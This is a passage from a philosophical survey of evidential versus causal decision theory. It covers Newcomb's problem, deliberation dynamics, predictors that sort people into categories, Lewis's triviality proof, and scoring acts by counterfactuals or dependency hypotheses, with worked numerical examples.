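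Eells responded by giving the agent a sense of urgency that makes her avoid indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that this urgency is not part of the credences and utilities that the evidential rule uses, so Eells has in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also finds it unclear why urgency should push the agent towards taking both boxes rather than one.

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for changing p but drops the link between p and the gap. In his model the two conditional probabilities move towards each other whatever the agent is inclined to do, and once equal they stay equal. Suppose they start at 0.9 and 0.1, and each round of reflection halves the gap. After nine rounds the gap is about 0.0016 and taking one box still scores higher, so p may have been falling until then. After the tenth round the gap is about 0.0008 and taking both boxes scores higher, so p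 rises until she is certain that she will take both. Her final probability for the million depends on further assumptions. In one version she ends at even odds, which Huttegger regards as an artifact of a simplification, and in another she becomes certain that the box is empty.

Skyrms's agent stops when the two scores are equal. Huttegger asks why a rational agent would stop there, when her act is still evidence about the box and further thought might uncover more of that evidence. In his model the stopping point is also fragile, because she starts moving towards taking both boxes if her act becomes even slightly weaker evidence about the box. This is a good reply to Skyrms, but it depends mostly on the assumption that the evidence keeps getting weaker, which critics of the tickle defense dispute.

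Huttegger accepts that deliberation need not stop an act from being evidence about the box. Deliberation may cycle without producing information. More importantly, the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Her act then remains evidence about the box even after she has learned all she can about her beliefs and desires. If that evidence is strong enough, she may take one box, so the reconciliation fails in this case.

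Huttegger thinks such an agent is in a peculiar position because she does not see herself as acting with *integrity*, his term for choosing purely on the basis of her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. Hidden factors affect her choice, and she regards herself partly as an outside observer would. A causal decision theorist who believed the same about herself would take both boxes, but Huttegger says she might be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

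The exception may cover a great deal. In Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, a demon scans the agent's brain the night before, and a brain scan could surely reveal things that introspection can't. Frank Ramsey made the stronger claim that our present choices are, for us as we make them, irrelevant to any past event. That would leave no exception, but Huttegger doesn't rely on it. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends Huttegger's framework to unstable decisions, where leaning towards one act can make another look better.

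### Predicting people by category

It is disputed whether anyone could face a problem in which self-knowledge leaves the correlation intact. Ahmed calls Newcomb's problem science fiction. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejected the real-life examples that had been proposed and challenged the problem's supporters to produce "a fully described decision problem" and explain how a rational agent could have the conditional probabilities it requires. Neal took up the challenge in August 2026. He sets aside near-perfect predictors, who he thinks would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and looks for one who is right often enough to make the two rules disagree.

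He begins by stating what the agent's credences must be like. Let C mean that the prediction is correct, let R be the predictor's accuracy, and let B be everything the agent knows. Neal requires that

P(C|one box & B) = P(C|both boxes & B) = R

B includes her headache, her first inclination and any clever argument that has just occurred to her. If something in B screened off her act from the prediction, the condition would fail (unless R were one half), so Neal needs a case in which the agent has no tickle.

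His predictor sorts people into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four such attributes give sixteen categories. The predictor needs to know how often people in each category take one box. Asking them is unreliable because people often behave differently when real money is at stake. So the predictor uses faked evidence to convince a sample of people that he already has a certain accuracy, and watches what they choose. If their choices don't allow that accuracy, he tries again with a lower figure, until he announces one he can achieve.

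In Neal's main example, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor who always forecasts the majority choice in each category is right for 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make the two accuracies equal, he has to randomize. If he predicts one box for everybody in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, he is right for 77.0% of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers. In an example with three categories, the equal accuracy is 70.7%. Neal made up the proportions behind these figures, and nobody has run the scheme, but the accuracies are far above the 50.05% at which the evidential rule starts to favor one box.

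Whether the agent's own credences match depends on what she knows:

- If she knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one box for it, her choice tells her nothing more about the prediction. The category screens it off, and there is no Newcomb problem.
- If she doesn't know her category, perhaps because it depends on gene variants, and knows nothing else relevant to how she will choose, her credence that the prediction is correct is exactly R.
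- If she knows her category but not how its members tend to choose, her own choice is evidence about them, and so about the prediction. With R at 0.7 and two equally large categories, her credence is 0.7 under Neal's assumptions. When the categories contain 80% and 20% of people, it is about 0.72 in the larger and 0.63 in the smaller.

Neal's condition can fail by a wide margin if she has firm expectations about her own category. In his most extreme example, her credence that the prediction is correct is 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both. The evidential rule still favors one box. The probability that the million is there is 0.769 if she takes one box and 1 − 0.287 = 0.713 if she takes both, so the scores are 769,000 and 714,000. The two rules can therefore conflict even when Neal's condition does not hold.

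He also describes an impersonal version in which the predictor knows nothing about the individual. The predictor fills everyone's box if most people take one box and leaves everyone's empty if most take both. The agent knows that the share who take one box is either R or 1 − R, thinks the two equally likely, and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, her credence that most people do so becomes 0.5R/(0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R. Her choice is evidence about what people like her do, and therefore about whether the box is full.

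The closest thing to real data is an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. No such program existed. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of those who took one box and 71% of those who took both. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people's answers. He also doesn't count the experiment as a genuine Newcomb problem, partly because only about a dollar was at stake.

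Neal regards private knowledge, including the agent's knowledge of her own deliberations, as the biggest threat to his scenarios. His calculation for someone who doesn't know her category assumes that she has no other information about how she will choose. An agent with the complete self-knowledge that Eells imagined would have such information. She could estimate her category from where her reasoning was leading and would learn nothing further by acting. So Neal has a good answer to Bermúdez for people with ordinary self-knowledge, for whom the correlation can survive. Lewis reached roughly the same conclusion. Neal himself thinks that these people should take both boxes and that following the evidential rule would be a mistake.

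### Can a deliberator predict her own act?

Skyrms, Eells and Huttegger all give the agent a credence in her own act while she is still deciding. Levi has long held that she should not have one because, in his phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. A fairly modest part of his view is that an agent choosing between two acts must regard each as a serious possibility, since there is no point in deliberating about something she is certain she won't do. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) also uses an argument about bets to defend the stronger claim that she should assign the acts no probabilities at all.

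The student scores studying at 0.1 and going out at −0.6. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays 10 units of utility if she studies. If the bet costs 9, she can buy it and study, and end up with 1.1 instead of 0.1. She should be willing to pay anything up to 10, so her betting rate on studying is 1. If betting rates measure credences, she is certain that she will study. But then going out is no longer a serious possibility, and studying is her only option. The same argument applies whenever an agent prefers one act to another. The only acts open to an agent would be the ones she rates best, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi concludes that an agent's credences, of the kind that guide bets, should not extend to the acts she is choosing between.

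Now suppose the bet pays 10 if she goes out. At any price below 9.3 she does best to buy it and go out, because −0.6 + 10 − 9.3 = 0.1. Her betting rates are therefore 1 on studying and 0.93 on going out. These can't both be her credences, because credences in two incompatible acts can't add up to more than 1. Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet on the agent's own act just adds a reward to that act, so her response shows what she wants rather than what she expects.

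Rabinowicz concluded that an agent's betting rates can differ from her credences, and that she may have a credence that no bet can measure. Levi replied that he had never called such credences incoherent. He thinks an agent may have them if she likes, but that they are useless to her if she can't use them to work out the value of a bet or anything else.

Joyce's main reply, in a 2002 paper that Liu and Price discuss at length, is that probabilities for one's own acts have another use. He agrees that "I'll probably do it, so I should" is terrible reasoning, and says one can avoid it by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of its score. But an agent who thinks an act is under her control believes that she will do it if she decides to and won't if she doesn't. Her credence in the act then equals her credence that she will decide on it. Joyce thinks we need credences about our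 decisions to explain how deliberation causes action. For example, as an agent comes to prefer studying, she becomes more confident that she will decide to study, and when she is certain of it, she has made up her mind.

This makes her credence look like wishful thinking, since it follows her preferences and not her evidence. Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. If believing that she will decide to study is enough to make it true, the belief provides its own evidence. In 2007 he generalized this into the *evidential autonomy thesis*, according to which a rational agent may, while deliberating, disregard any evidence she has about which act she will probably choose. A man who has ordered dessert on nine of the last ten evenings need not be 90% confident, while he reads the menu, that he will order it tonight. The thesis covers only acts that he is deciding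 about now and regards as entirely up to him. If he wonders what he will order next month, he should take his record into account.

Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Ramsey wrote that when one is deliberating about an act, whether one will do it is "not an intellectual problem", because one is making it true or false, not trying to discover which it is. Joyce accepts that beliefs about such acts are unlike any others. He counts a growing intention as partly a belief, whereas Ramsey and Levi count as beliefs only states that respond to evidence in the usual way. Joyce and Levi also differ little on how useful act probabilities are, since both describe them as a kind of epiphenomenon. Their disagreement about the psychology of deciding seems mainly verbal, but Levi also draws a conclusion about Newcomb's problem that doesn't depend on what one calls a belief.

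### Which scores need act probabilities

He argues that the problem is not a proper decision problem. Suppose all the agent knows about the predictor is that 95% of the people he expects to take one box do so, and that 95% of those he expects to take both do so. The evidential rule needs probabilities running the other way, from her act to the prediction. To get them she needs her credence s that he has predicted one box:

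P(predicted one box|take one box) = 0.95s/(0.95s + 0.05(1 − s))

This is 0.95 if s is 0.5, but only about 0.16 if s is 0.01. The denominator is her probability of taking one box. If she is not allowed to have that probability, she can't use the formula, and Levi concludes that the alleged conflict between the two theories never arises.

Neal's version avoids this step because he defines accuracy as the probability of a correct prediction given each act, which gives the agent the weights she needs from the start. Levi can hardly object to such weights in general, since he accepts rules that use probabilities conditional on an act without assigning a probability to the act itself.

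The scoring rules therefore differ in what they require:

| Rule | Weight on each state | Needs a probability for the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's basic score | Credence in the state | No |
| Evidential score, with conditional credence defined as a ratio | P(A & S)/P(A) | Yes, and it must be above zero |
| Evidential score, with conditional credence taken as basic | Credence in the state given the act | No |
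| Causal score using counterfactuals | Credence that S would hold if A were done | No |
| Causal score using dependency hypotheses | Credence in each hypothesis K | No |
| Skyrms's and Huttegger's models of deliberation | Evidential weights, updated as the agent deliberates | Yes |

An agent who has the weights for both an evidential and a causal score may find that she has act probabilities after all. Suppose her credence in the million is 0.95 given that she takes one box and 0.05 given that she takes both. If p is her probability of taking both, her unconditional credence in the million must be

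P(M) = 0.95(1 − p) + 0.05p

A credence of 0.5 in the million commits her to p = 0.5, and a credence of 0.14 commits her to p = 0.9. So p can affect the score through the credences in the causal formula, even though p itself doesn't appear there. With p at 0.5, the causal scores are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. With p at 0.9, they are 140,000 and 141,000. In Newcomb's problem the difference is always 1,000, so p doesn't affect the choice. In problems where neither act dominates the other, a change in p can reverse the order of the two scores.

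## Scoring an act by counterfactual conditionals

Robert Stalnaker proposed the first causal score in a 1972 letter to Lewis. He took "the probability of S if A" to be the agent's credence that the counterfactual conditional A □→ S is true.

He had published an account of when such conditionals are true four years earlier. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, A □→ S is true if and only if S holds at the nearest possible world in which the agent does A. The nearest world is the one most similar to the world where the conditional is evaluated. For example, "if I studied, I would pass" is true just when the speaker passes in the world most like this one in which she studies. If she does study in this world, then this world is the nearest one, because every world is most similar to itself.

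Stalnaker's rule puts credences in these conditionals where Jeffrey's rule has conditional credences:

U(A) = P(A □→ S₁)u(A & S₁) + P(A □→ S₂)u(A & S₂) + … + P(A □→ Sₙ)u(A & Sₙ)

Gibbard and Harper developed the rule and published it in 1978. They took U to measure how well an act would serve the agent's goals, whereas V measures the act's news value.

The student with the exam has already used these weights without the notation. Each column of her redescribed table fixes which conditionals are true. "If I studied, I would pass" is true in the first two columns and has probability 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, while "if I went out, I would pass" is true only in the first and has probability 0.2. Studying therefore scores 0.1 and going out −0.6, as before. In the version where the exam tests a fixed talent, both conditionals are true if she has the talent and false if she doesn't. If she thinks she is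 as likely to study as not, each has probability 0.55. Studying then scores 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−8) = −3.05 and going out scores 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × (−2) = 1.85, so she should go out, whereas the evidential rule gives each act the same score in both versions.

The rule scores an act by the states that would hold if it were performed, regardless of what would cause them. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow discusses Brian Hedden's example of someone who wants a window broken and sees another person's rock already flying towards it. If she throws her own rock, it will deflect the first one and break the window instead. Suppose a broken window is worth 10 to her and throwing subtracts 1. The window would break either way, so throwing scores 9 and doing nothing scores 10. Her throw would cause the breakage, and Gallow thinks she would be to blame for it, but she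 has no influence over whether the window breaks. Gallow argues that causal decision theory has always been about influence in this sense.

### Newcomb's problem in both tables

Let m be the agent's credence that the predictor has forecast one box. He made his forecast before she chose, so the nearest world in which she takes one box and the nearest world in which she takes both contain the same forecast as the actual world. "If I took one box, he would have forecast one box" is therefore true exactly when he has forecast one box, and so is "if I took both boxes, he would have forecast one box". Each has probability m, and the scores are

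- one box: m × 1,000,000 + (1 − m) × 0 = 1,000,000m
- both boxes: m × 1,001,000 + (1 − m) × 1,000 = 1,000,000m + 1,000

Now take the other table, whose columns are "prediction correct" and "prediction mistaken". She would make him right by taking one box if he has forecast one, and by taking both if he has forecast both, so the weights are

| | Prediction would be correct | Prediction would be mistaken |
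|---|---|---|
| Take one box | m | 1 − m |
| Take both boxes | 1 − m | m |

and the scores are

- one box: m × 1,000,000 + (1 − m) × 0 = 1,000,000m
- both boxes: (1 − m) × 1,000 + m × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000m + 1,000

Taking both boxes scores 1,000 more than taking one box in each table. Savage's basic score favored different acts in the two tables because it gave each column a single weight. With Stalnaker's weights, a causal decision theorist no longer has to argue that only one of the tables has the proper states. The predictor's accuracy also no longer affects the difference between the scores. It may affect m, but m adds the same amount to both.

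### When the two rules agree

The two rules often give the same scores, and Gibbard and Harper proved a theorem about when they do. They assume two principles about the conditional, which Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, sets out:

- *Modus ponens*: if A and A □→ S are both true, S is true.
- *Conditional excluded middle*: either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true.

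So whenever the agent does A, the conditional A □→ S is true exactly when S is. If she does A and A □→ S is true, S follows by modus ponens. Conversely, suppose she does A and S is true. By conditional excluded middle, either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. If A □→ not-S were true, S would be false by modus ponens, so A □→ S must be true.

Now consider her credence in the conditional on the supposition that she does A, assuming that P(A) is above zero:

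P(A □→ S|A) = P((A □→ S) & A)/P(A) = P(S & A)/P(A) = P(S|A)

The middle step swaps A □→ S for S, which is allowed because the two agree wherever she does A. Suppose also that the conditional is probabilistically independent of the act, so that learning she will do A would leave her credence in A □→ S unchanged. Then the left-hand side equals P(A □→ S), and so

P(A □→ S) = P(S|A)

If every state's conditional is independent of the act, then U(A) = V(A). If a state's conditional is not independent of the act, the two rules give that state different weights, although the total scores may still be equal.

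The student who can improve her chances by studying meets the condition, because her decision to study tells her nothing about which column of her redescribed table she is in. The agent in front of the boxes does not meet it. Suppose she is as likely to take one box as both, and 95% confident that the predictor has foreseen her choice. Her credences are

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
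| Take one box | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Take both boxes | 0.025 | 0.475 |

The conditional "If I took one box, I would get the million" is true throughout the left-hand column, including the cell where she takes both boxes, so its probability is 0.5. Given that she takes one box, its probability rises to 0.475/0.5 = 0.95. Her act is evidence about whether the conditional is true, but does not make it true.

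Splitting her credence in the conditional into two parts shows where the rules diverge:

P(A □→ S) = P(A) × P(S|A) + P(not-A) × P(A □→ S|not-A)

The evidential weight, P(S|A), depends only on the worlds in which she does A. The causal weight also depends on what A would have led to in the worlds in which she does something else. For one-boxing and the million, the causal weight is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. The two weights get closer as she becomes more confident that she will do A. Fusco uses this fact against theories that score an act by the credences the agent would have after choosing it.

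### No conditional can always match

So far the evidential rule has used conditional probabilities and the causal rule has used conditionals. An evidential decision theorist might hope to use a conditional as well. English seems to have a suitable one. Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, uses a well-known pair of examples about the assassination of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't murder Kennedy, someone else did.
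- If Oswald hadn't murdered Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered should accept the *indicative* conditional "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but most people reject the *counterfactual* "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The philosopher Ernest Adams held that people are willing to assert an indicative conditional to the extent that its second part is probable given its first. The simplest explanation would be that the conditional A → C is a proposition whose probability is always P(C|A). Jeffrey's rule would then also weight outcomes by the probabilities of conditionals, and the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory would be about which kind of conditional an agent should use.

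Lewis showed in 1976 that no such proposition exists, except in trivial cases. The student's case illustrates his proof. Her credence in passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.55 overall. Suppose her credence in "study → pass" equals her conditional credence, both now and after she learns anything new.

1. If she learned that she was going to pass, her credence in "study → pass" would become P(pass|study & pass), which is 1.
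2. If she learned that she was going to fail, it would become P(pass|study & fail), which is 0.
3. Her present credence in any proposition is the average of her credences in it given a pass and given a fail, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. So her credence in "study → pass" is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55.
4. But by assumption it is 0.9.

In general, for any A and C such that both A & C and A & not-C have positive probability,

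P(A → C) = P(A → C|C)P(C) + P(A → C|not-C)P(not-C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C)

If P(A → C) were always P(C|A), then P(C|A) would equal P(C), and nothing could ever be evidence for anything else.

The counterfactual conditional escapes the contradiction at step 2. Suppose the student learns that she is going to fail. Either she would have failed anyway (0.1), or studying would have helped and she went out (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). Her credence in "if I had studied, I would have passed" should therefore be 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78. Averaging her credence in the conditional over passing and failing now gives 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.78 ≈ 0.9, as it should. So the counterfactual's probability can match the conditional probability before she gets the news, but not afterwards.

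Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, answers some of the objections to the proof. One objection is that perhaps nobody ever learns only that C is false, since what a person learns is usually more specific. Lewis replies that one can use a finite list of the specific things a person might learn, exactly one of which will be true. The terms for the items incompatible with C drop out, and the same contradiction follows. Another objection is that perhaps evidence should never make anyone completely certain. Lewis then assumes that the person updates by a method of Jeffrey's, which raises the probability of the evidence without taking it to 1, and derives a contradiction from that too.

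Lewis says that his arguments don't apply if the arrow expresses a different proposition for each state of belief, a view that Stalnaker and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had explored. The student's "study → pass" would then mean something else after she got her news. This view wouldn't help to merge the two decision rules, however, because whether the student would pass if she studied doesn't depend on what she believes about it. If A □→ S has one meaning for all believers, its probability must sometimes differ from P(S|A).

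### The coin bet

Many philosophers reject conditional excluded middle, the second of Gibbard and Harper's principles, because of cases involving chance. Suppose a fair coin stays in someone's pocket all day. Fusco thinks the closest world where it is tossed and lands heads should be just as close as the closest one where it is tossed and lands tails. If so, no single world where it is tossed is nearest. On Lewis's account, A □→ S is true only if S holds at all the nearest worlds where the agent does A, so "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false.

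Gallow shows what this does to the rule. Someone offers the agent a $1 bet on the toss of a coin for a price of $100. If she takes it, she will lose $99 on heads and $100 on tails. If both "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are false at every world, she should give both a probability of zero, and then

U(take the bet) = 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0

Declining also scores 0, so the rule permits her to take a bet that is certain to lose her at least $99. With weights of one half, the bet would score −99.5.

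The mistake arises because the weights don't add up to 1, which, as Schwarz points out in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, skews an act's score towards zero. This matters because utilities have no natural zero. If we add 100 to all of the agent's utilities, heads is worth 1, tails 0 and declining 100. Her preferences don't change, but the bet still scores 0 while declining scores 100, so the rule now forbids the bet. If the weights for each act add up to 1, adding 100 to every utility adds 100 to every score.

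An act's score also comes to depend on how one divides up the states. Cantwell notes that on Lewis's account "if A, then heads" and "if A, then tails" can both be false while "if A, then heads or tails" is true. Suppose the agent can pay $100 to watch the coin land and wins nothing either way. Paying scores −100 if "heads or tails" is a single state, but 0 if heads and tails are separate states. Cantwell calls such a theory "intolerably sensitive" to how one partitions the outcomes.

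One might therefore insist on conditional excluded middle, but Gallow explains that this may not be enough. Stalnaker later allowed that nothing may settle which of several worlds is nearest. On this view, a sentence is determinately true if it is true on every choice of nearest world. "Either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is determinately true because every choice makes one half of it true, but neither half is true on every choice. An agent whose credence in a conditional is her credence that it is determinately true will therefore still give both halves credence zero, and the problem with the coin bet returns. The rule needs a stronger assumption, which Gallow calls *counterfactual determinacy*: for every available act A and every world, there is one outcome O such that A □→ O is true at that world.

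Causal decision theorists have responded to the objection from chance in different ways. Hedden is attracted to counterfactual determinacy. If he is right, there is a fact about how the coin would land, and an agent who doesn't know it can give each conditional a credence of one half. This gives the right verdict on the bet, but it requires a fact about an untossed coin that nothing else in the world explains. Lewis thought the objection decisive and changed the conditionals so that they describe what the chances would be. Gibbard and Harper themselves had reservations about conditional excluded middle.

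Cantwell defends Stalnaker's later view by separating credence from determinate truth. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, someone can be fairly confident that it will land heads if she flips it, even though nothing yet makes this true. If she flips it and gets heads, her guess was right. Lewis had held that such a conditional is false in a chancy world. Cantwell answers that it may be wrong to assert the conditional because nobody could know it in advance, even if it isn't false. On this view, credences of one half in the two conditionals about a fair coin are reasonable, and they add up to 1. This seems a natural account of how people think about bets they are going to take. But an agent also has to score the acts she rejects, and it is less clear what a credence about a declined bet would be a guess about, since the coin is never flipped.

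Making the conditional more strictly causal brings back the same problem. Howard Sobel suggested a conditional that is true only if S already holds and would still hold if the agent did A, or if S doesn't hold but A would cause it to hold. Schwarz applies this to Sobel's own rule, which uses whole possible worlds as its states. Most of what happens in a world is not a consequence of what the agent does now, so it is hard to see how the whole world could be. If it never is, the rule counts only worlds that are already actual. Suppose someone who cares only about money can take $1.00 or $0.50 and thinks there is a 10% chance she will take the dollar. Taking the dollar then scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and taking the fifty cents scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the rule favors the smaller sum. Schwarz doubts that Sobel meant anything so absurd, but any causal restriction that makes a difference will leave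 out some of the weight.

### The same states in different words

Another objection applies even if there is always a single nearest world. In *An argument against some causal decision theories*, it is raining hard and the agent has almost decided to stay in, with only a 20% chance of going for a walk. A walk is worth 5 if it's dry and −5 if it's wet, and staying in is worth at most 1. The obvious states are "dry" and "wet", but suppose she describes the dry state as follows:

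> Either it isn't raining, or I go for a walk if and only if I don't actually go for a walk.

The second half contradicts itself, so the whole sentence is true exactly when it isn't raining. But under the supposition that she walks, "actually" still refers to the real world, where she has a 0.8 probability of staying in. If she does stay in, "If I walked, then I would be walking if and only if I don't actually walk" is true. The supposedly dry state therefore gets a weight of at least 0.8, and walking scores at least 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3, so she would walk in the rain if she followed the rule.

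The calculation gives the sentence two different meanings. A walk in this state can be worth 5 only if the state means that it's dry, but the state can have a weight of 0.8 only if it can hold at a walking-world where it's pouring. Someone who follows Stalnaker's theory can avoid this by treating a state as a set of worlds and counting A □→ S as true when the nearest A-world belongs to the set, however she words her description of the set. But the rule then relies on a technical operation on worlds, and the English sentence "if I did A, S would hold" is a convenient description of that operation that can mislead.

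### Are the conditionals true?

In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, Hunter and Richter (1978) promptly disputed the truth-values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper had given to the counterfactuals in their analysis of Newcomb's problem. If the objection is right, Gibbard and Harper's method doesn't adequately represent rational choice.

When the predictor never makes mistakes, an agent who hasn't decided yet would naturally say "if I took one box, I would get a million" and "if I took both, I would get only a thousand". According to Gibbard and Harper, the conditional about the act she isn't going to do is false. If she is going to take both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and taking only that box would get her nothing. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions this as a claim about English, because English speakers often let the past vary with the act they are supposing.

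Dorst makes the worry precise. If the agent is so confident that the predictor is right, she presumably thinks he is right in nearly all nearby worlds. Suppose he is right in all of them. Then in the nearest world where she takes one box, he forecast one box and put in the million, and in the nearest world where she takes both, he left the box empty. "If I took one box, I would get the million" has probability 1, and "if I took both, I would get the million" has probability 0. Taking one box scores 1,000,000 and taking both scores 1,000, so Stalnaker's rule favors taking one box after all.

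Gibbard and Harper's best answer to both objections is to stipulate how the conditional in their rule works, so that they don't have to defend a claim about English. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which argues for taking one box, concedes that they can do this. They can require the nearest world to share the actual past up to the moment of choice, including what the predictor did. The nearest world where the agent does something else is then one where the predictor got it wrong, however good he is.

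This also answers Dorst's argument from the agent's confidence. Suppose the agent thinks she is in a world where she takes one box and it is full, or one where she takes both and the opaque box is empty. The predictor is right in both, so she can be certain that he is right. Yet for each of these worlds, the nearest one in which she chooses differently has the same contents in the opaque box, so the predictor is wrong there. The agent is certain that she is not in any of the worlds where he is wrong. Dorst assumes that the worlds the agent thinks she might be in largely overlap with the worlds near her own, but under the stipulation they don't.

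Because Gibbard and Harper stipulate what the conditional means, they cannot support the rule just by pointing out that sensible people ask what would happen if they did this or that. Those people may be asking about a different conditional. Gibbard and Harper need another reason to think that their conditional is the one that matters, such as the fact that the agent has no influence over the past.

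*Two-boxing is irrational* denies that there is such a reason. Someone who has decided to take both boxes can describe her aim as getting more than she would get by taking one. The paper accepts that people can have such aims. For example, a businesswoman might want to make more from a deal than her rival would have made. If she thinks he would have made a million dollars, she now has a plain aim of making more than a million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. But the paper argues that an aim involving "would" can justify an act only if it produces a plain aim in this way, and that the two-boxer's doesn't. The two-boxer believes the opaque box is empty, so her plain aim would have to be getting more than nothing. She can't deny that she will also get more than nothing if she takes one box, because all her evidence still links taking one box with the million.

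A causal decision theorist will disagree with the last step. The agent believes that the opaque box is empty and that nothing she does can fill it. She can conclude that taking only that box would leave her with nothing, and that getting $1,000 is a plain aim that only taking both boxes will achieve. The paper's claim that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box depends on judging that "if" by her conditional credences, as an evidential decision theorist would.

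## Scoring over hypotheses about what depends on the act

Stalnaker's rule requires a fact about how an untossed coin would land. Around 1980, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis avoided this requirement by putting the causal information in the states instead of the weights, so that each state's weight can be the agent's plain credence in it. The student did something similar when she replaced "pass" and "fail" with states such as "pass only if I study".

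### Two formulas for one rule

Skyrms separates the facts an agent can influence from those she can't. Let K be a full specification of the relevant factors outside her influence, such as whether she carries a certain gene. Let C describe things she may influence, such as whether she gets cancer. The K's form one partition and the C's another. Skyrms's rule averages over the C's within each K and then averages the results over the K's:

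U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C|A & K)u(A & C & K)]

Lewis's states are *dependency hypotheses*. Each one gives a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend, or fail to depend, on what she does now. His rule is

U(A) = Σ P(K)u(A & K)

If A & K leaves open something the agent cares about, u(A & K) is itself an average, which Lewis calculates as Jeffrey does, as V(A & K). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expanding this average over the C's turns Lewis's formula into Skyrms's.

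Why should the weight be P(K) and not P(K|A)? Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, compares the rule with Jeffrey's. The evidential score is the same on every partition, so an agent can calculate it over the K's too, as Σ P(K|A)V(A & K). Subtracting the causal score leaves

V(A) − U(A) = Σ [P(K|A) − P(K)] × V(A & K)

Each square bracket is the amount by which learning of the act would change her credence in K. She has no influence over K, so the act can only give her evidence about it, and using P(K) leaves that evidence out. The inner average still uses P(C|A & K) because K fixes the other relevant factors, so any remaining link between A and C should reflect A's effect on C. If P(K|A) = P(K) for every K, all the brackets are zero and the two rules agree.

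Armendt stresses that the change of weights is justified only if the agent believes that the K's matter to the outcome and that her act does not influence which of them is true.

### When smoking does some harm

The smokers in the earlier examples were sure that cigarettes were harmless. Suppose instead that smoking slightly raises the risk of cancer and is also a sign of a gene that raises it a lot. The probabilities of cancer are

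| | Gene | No gene |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Don't smoke | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The agent's credence that she has the gene is 0.5. It would be 0.8 if she learned that she was going to smoke and 0.2 if she learned that she wasn't. Smoking is worth 3 to her and cancer −10. Smoking therefore has a value of 3 − 9 = −6 with the gene and 3 − 2 = 1 without it, while not smoking has a value of −8 with the gene and −1 without it. The evidential scores are

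- smoking: 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 1 = −4.6
- not smoking: 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.4

and the causal scores are

- smoking: 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.5
- not smoking: 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × (−1) = −4.5

Her probability of cancer is 0.76 given that she smokes and 0.24 given that she doesn't, a difference of 0.52. Smoking itself adds 0.10 to the risk, whether or not she has the gene. The other 0.42 arises because smoking is evidence that she has the gene. Her probability of having it is 0.6 higher given that she smokes, and the gene adds 0.7 to the risk. The causal rule counts only the 0.10, so the risk of cancer lowers smoking's score by 1 unit of utility relative to not smoking. Under the evidential rule, which counts the full 0.52, it lowers the score by 5.2.

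The rules therefore give different verdicts only if the pleasure of smoking is worth between 1 and 5.2. If it were worth 0.5, quitting would score higher under both. A causal decision theorist gives the harm full weight but doesn't count the bad news as part of it.

Real smokers may not be sure how much harm smoking does. Armendt explains that Skyrms's rule can handle this by including the rival causal hypotheses in the K's. Suppose a smoker's risk if she doesn't smoke is only 0.3 with the gene and 0.1 without it, and she thinks smoking is equally likely to add 0.10 or 0.60 to that risk, whatever her genes. Smoking then adds 0.35 on average, which lowers her expected utility by 3.5, more than the pleasure adds, so she should quit. She can use the rule without knowing which hypothesis is true, as long as she has a credence in each.

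### Chances in place of outcomes

Lewis thought there was often no fact about which outcome an act would have had, though there may still be a fact about how likely each outcome would have been. He therefore replaced "if I did A, S would hold" with "if I did A, the chance of S would be x", where a *chance* is a probability that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A dependency hypothesis then combines one such conditional for each act, and each conditional gives the chances of all the states.

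Scoring acts over hypotheses about what depends on them handles the $100 bet on a fair coin. An agent who is certain that heads and tails would each have a one-half chance gives the bet its correct score of −99.5 and declines it.

An agent who doesn't know the chances averages over her hypotheses about them. In Armendt's example, a coin favors one side by two to one, but the agent has no idea which. Her credence in heads is 1/2, though she knows the chance is either 2/3 or 1/3. A free bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 2/3 on one hypothesis and 1/3 on the other, so it scores 1/2.

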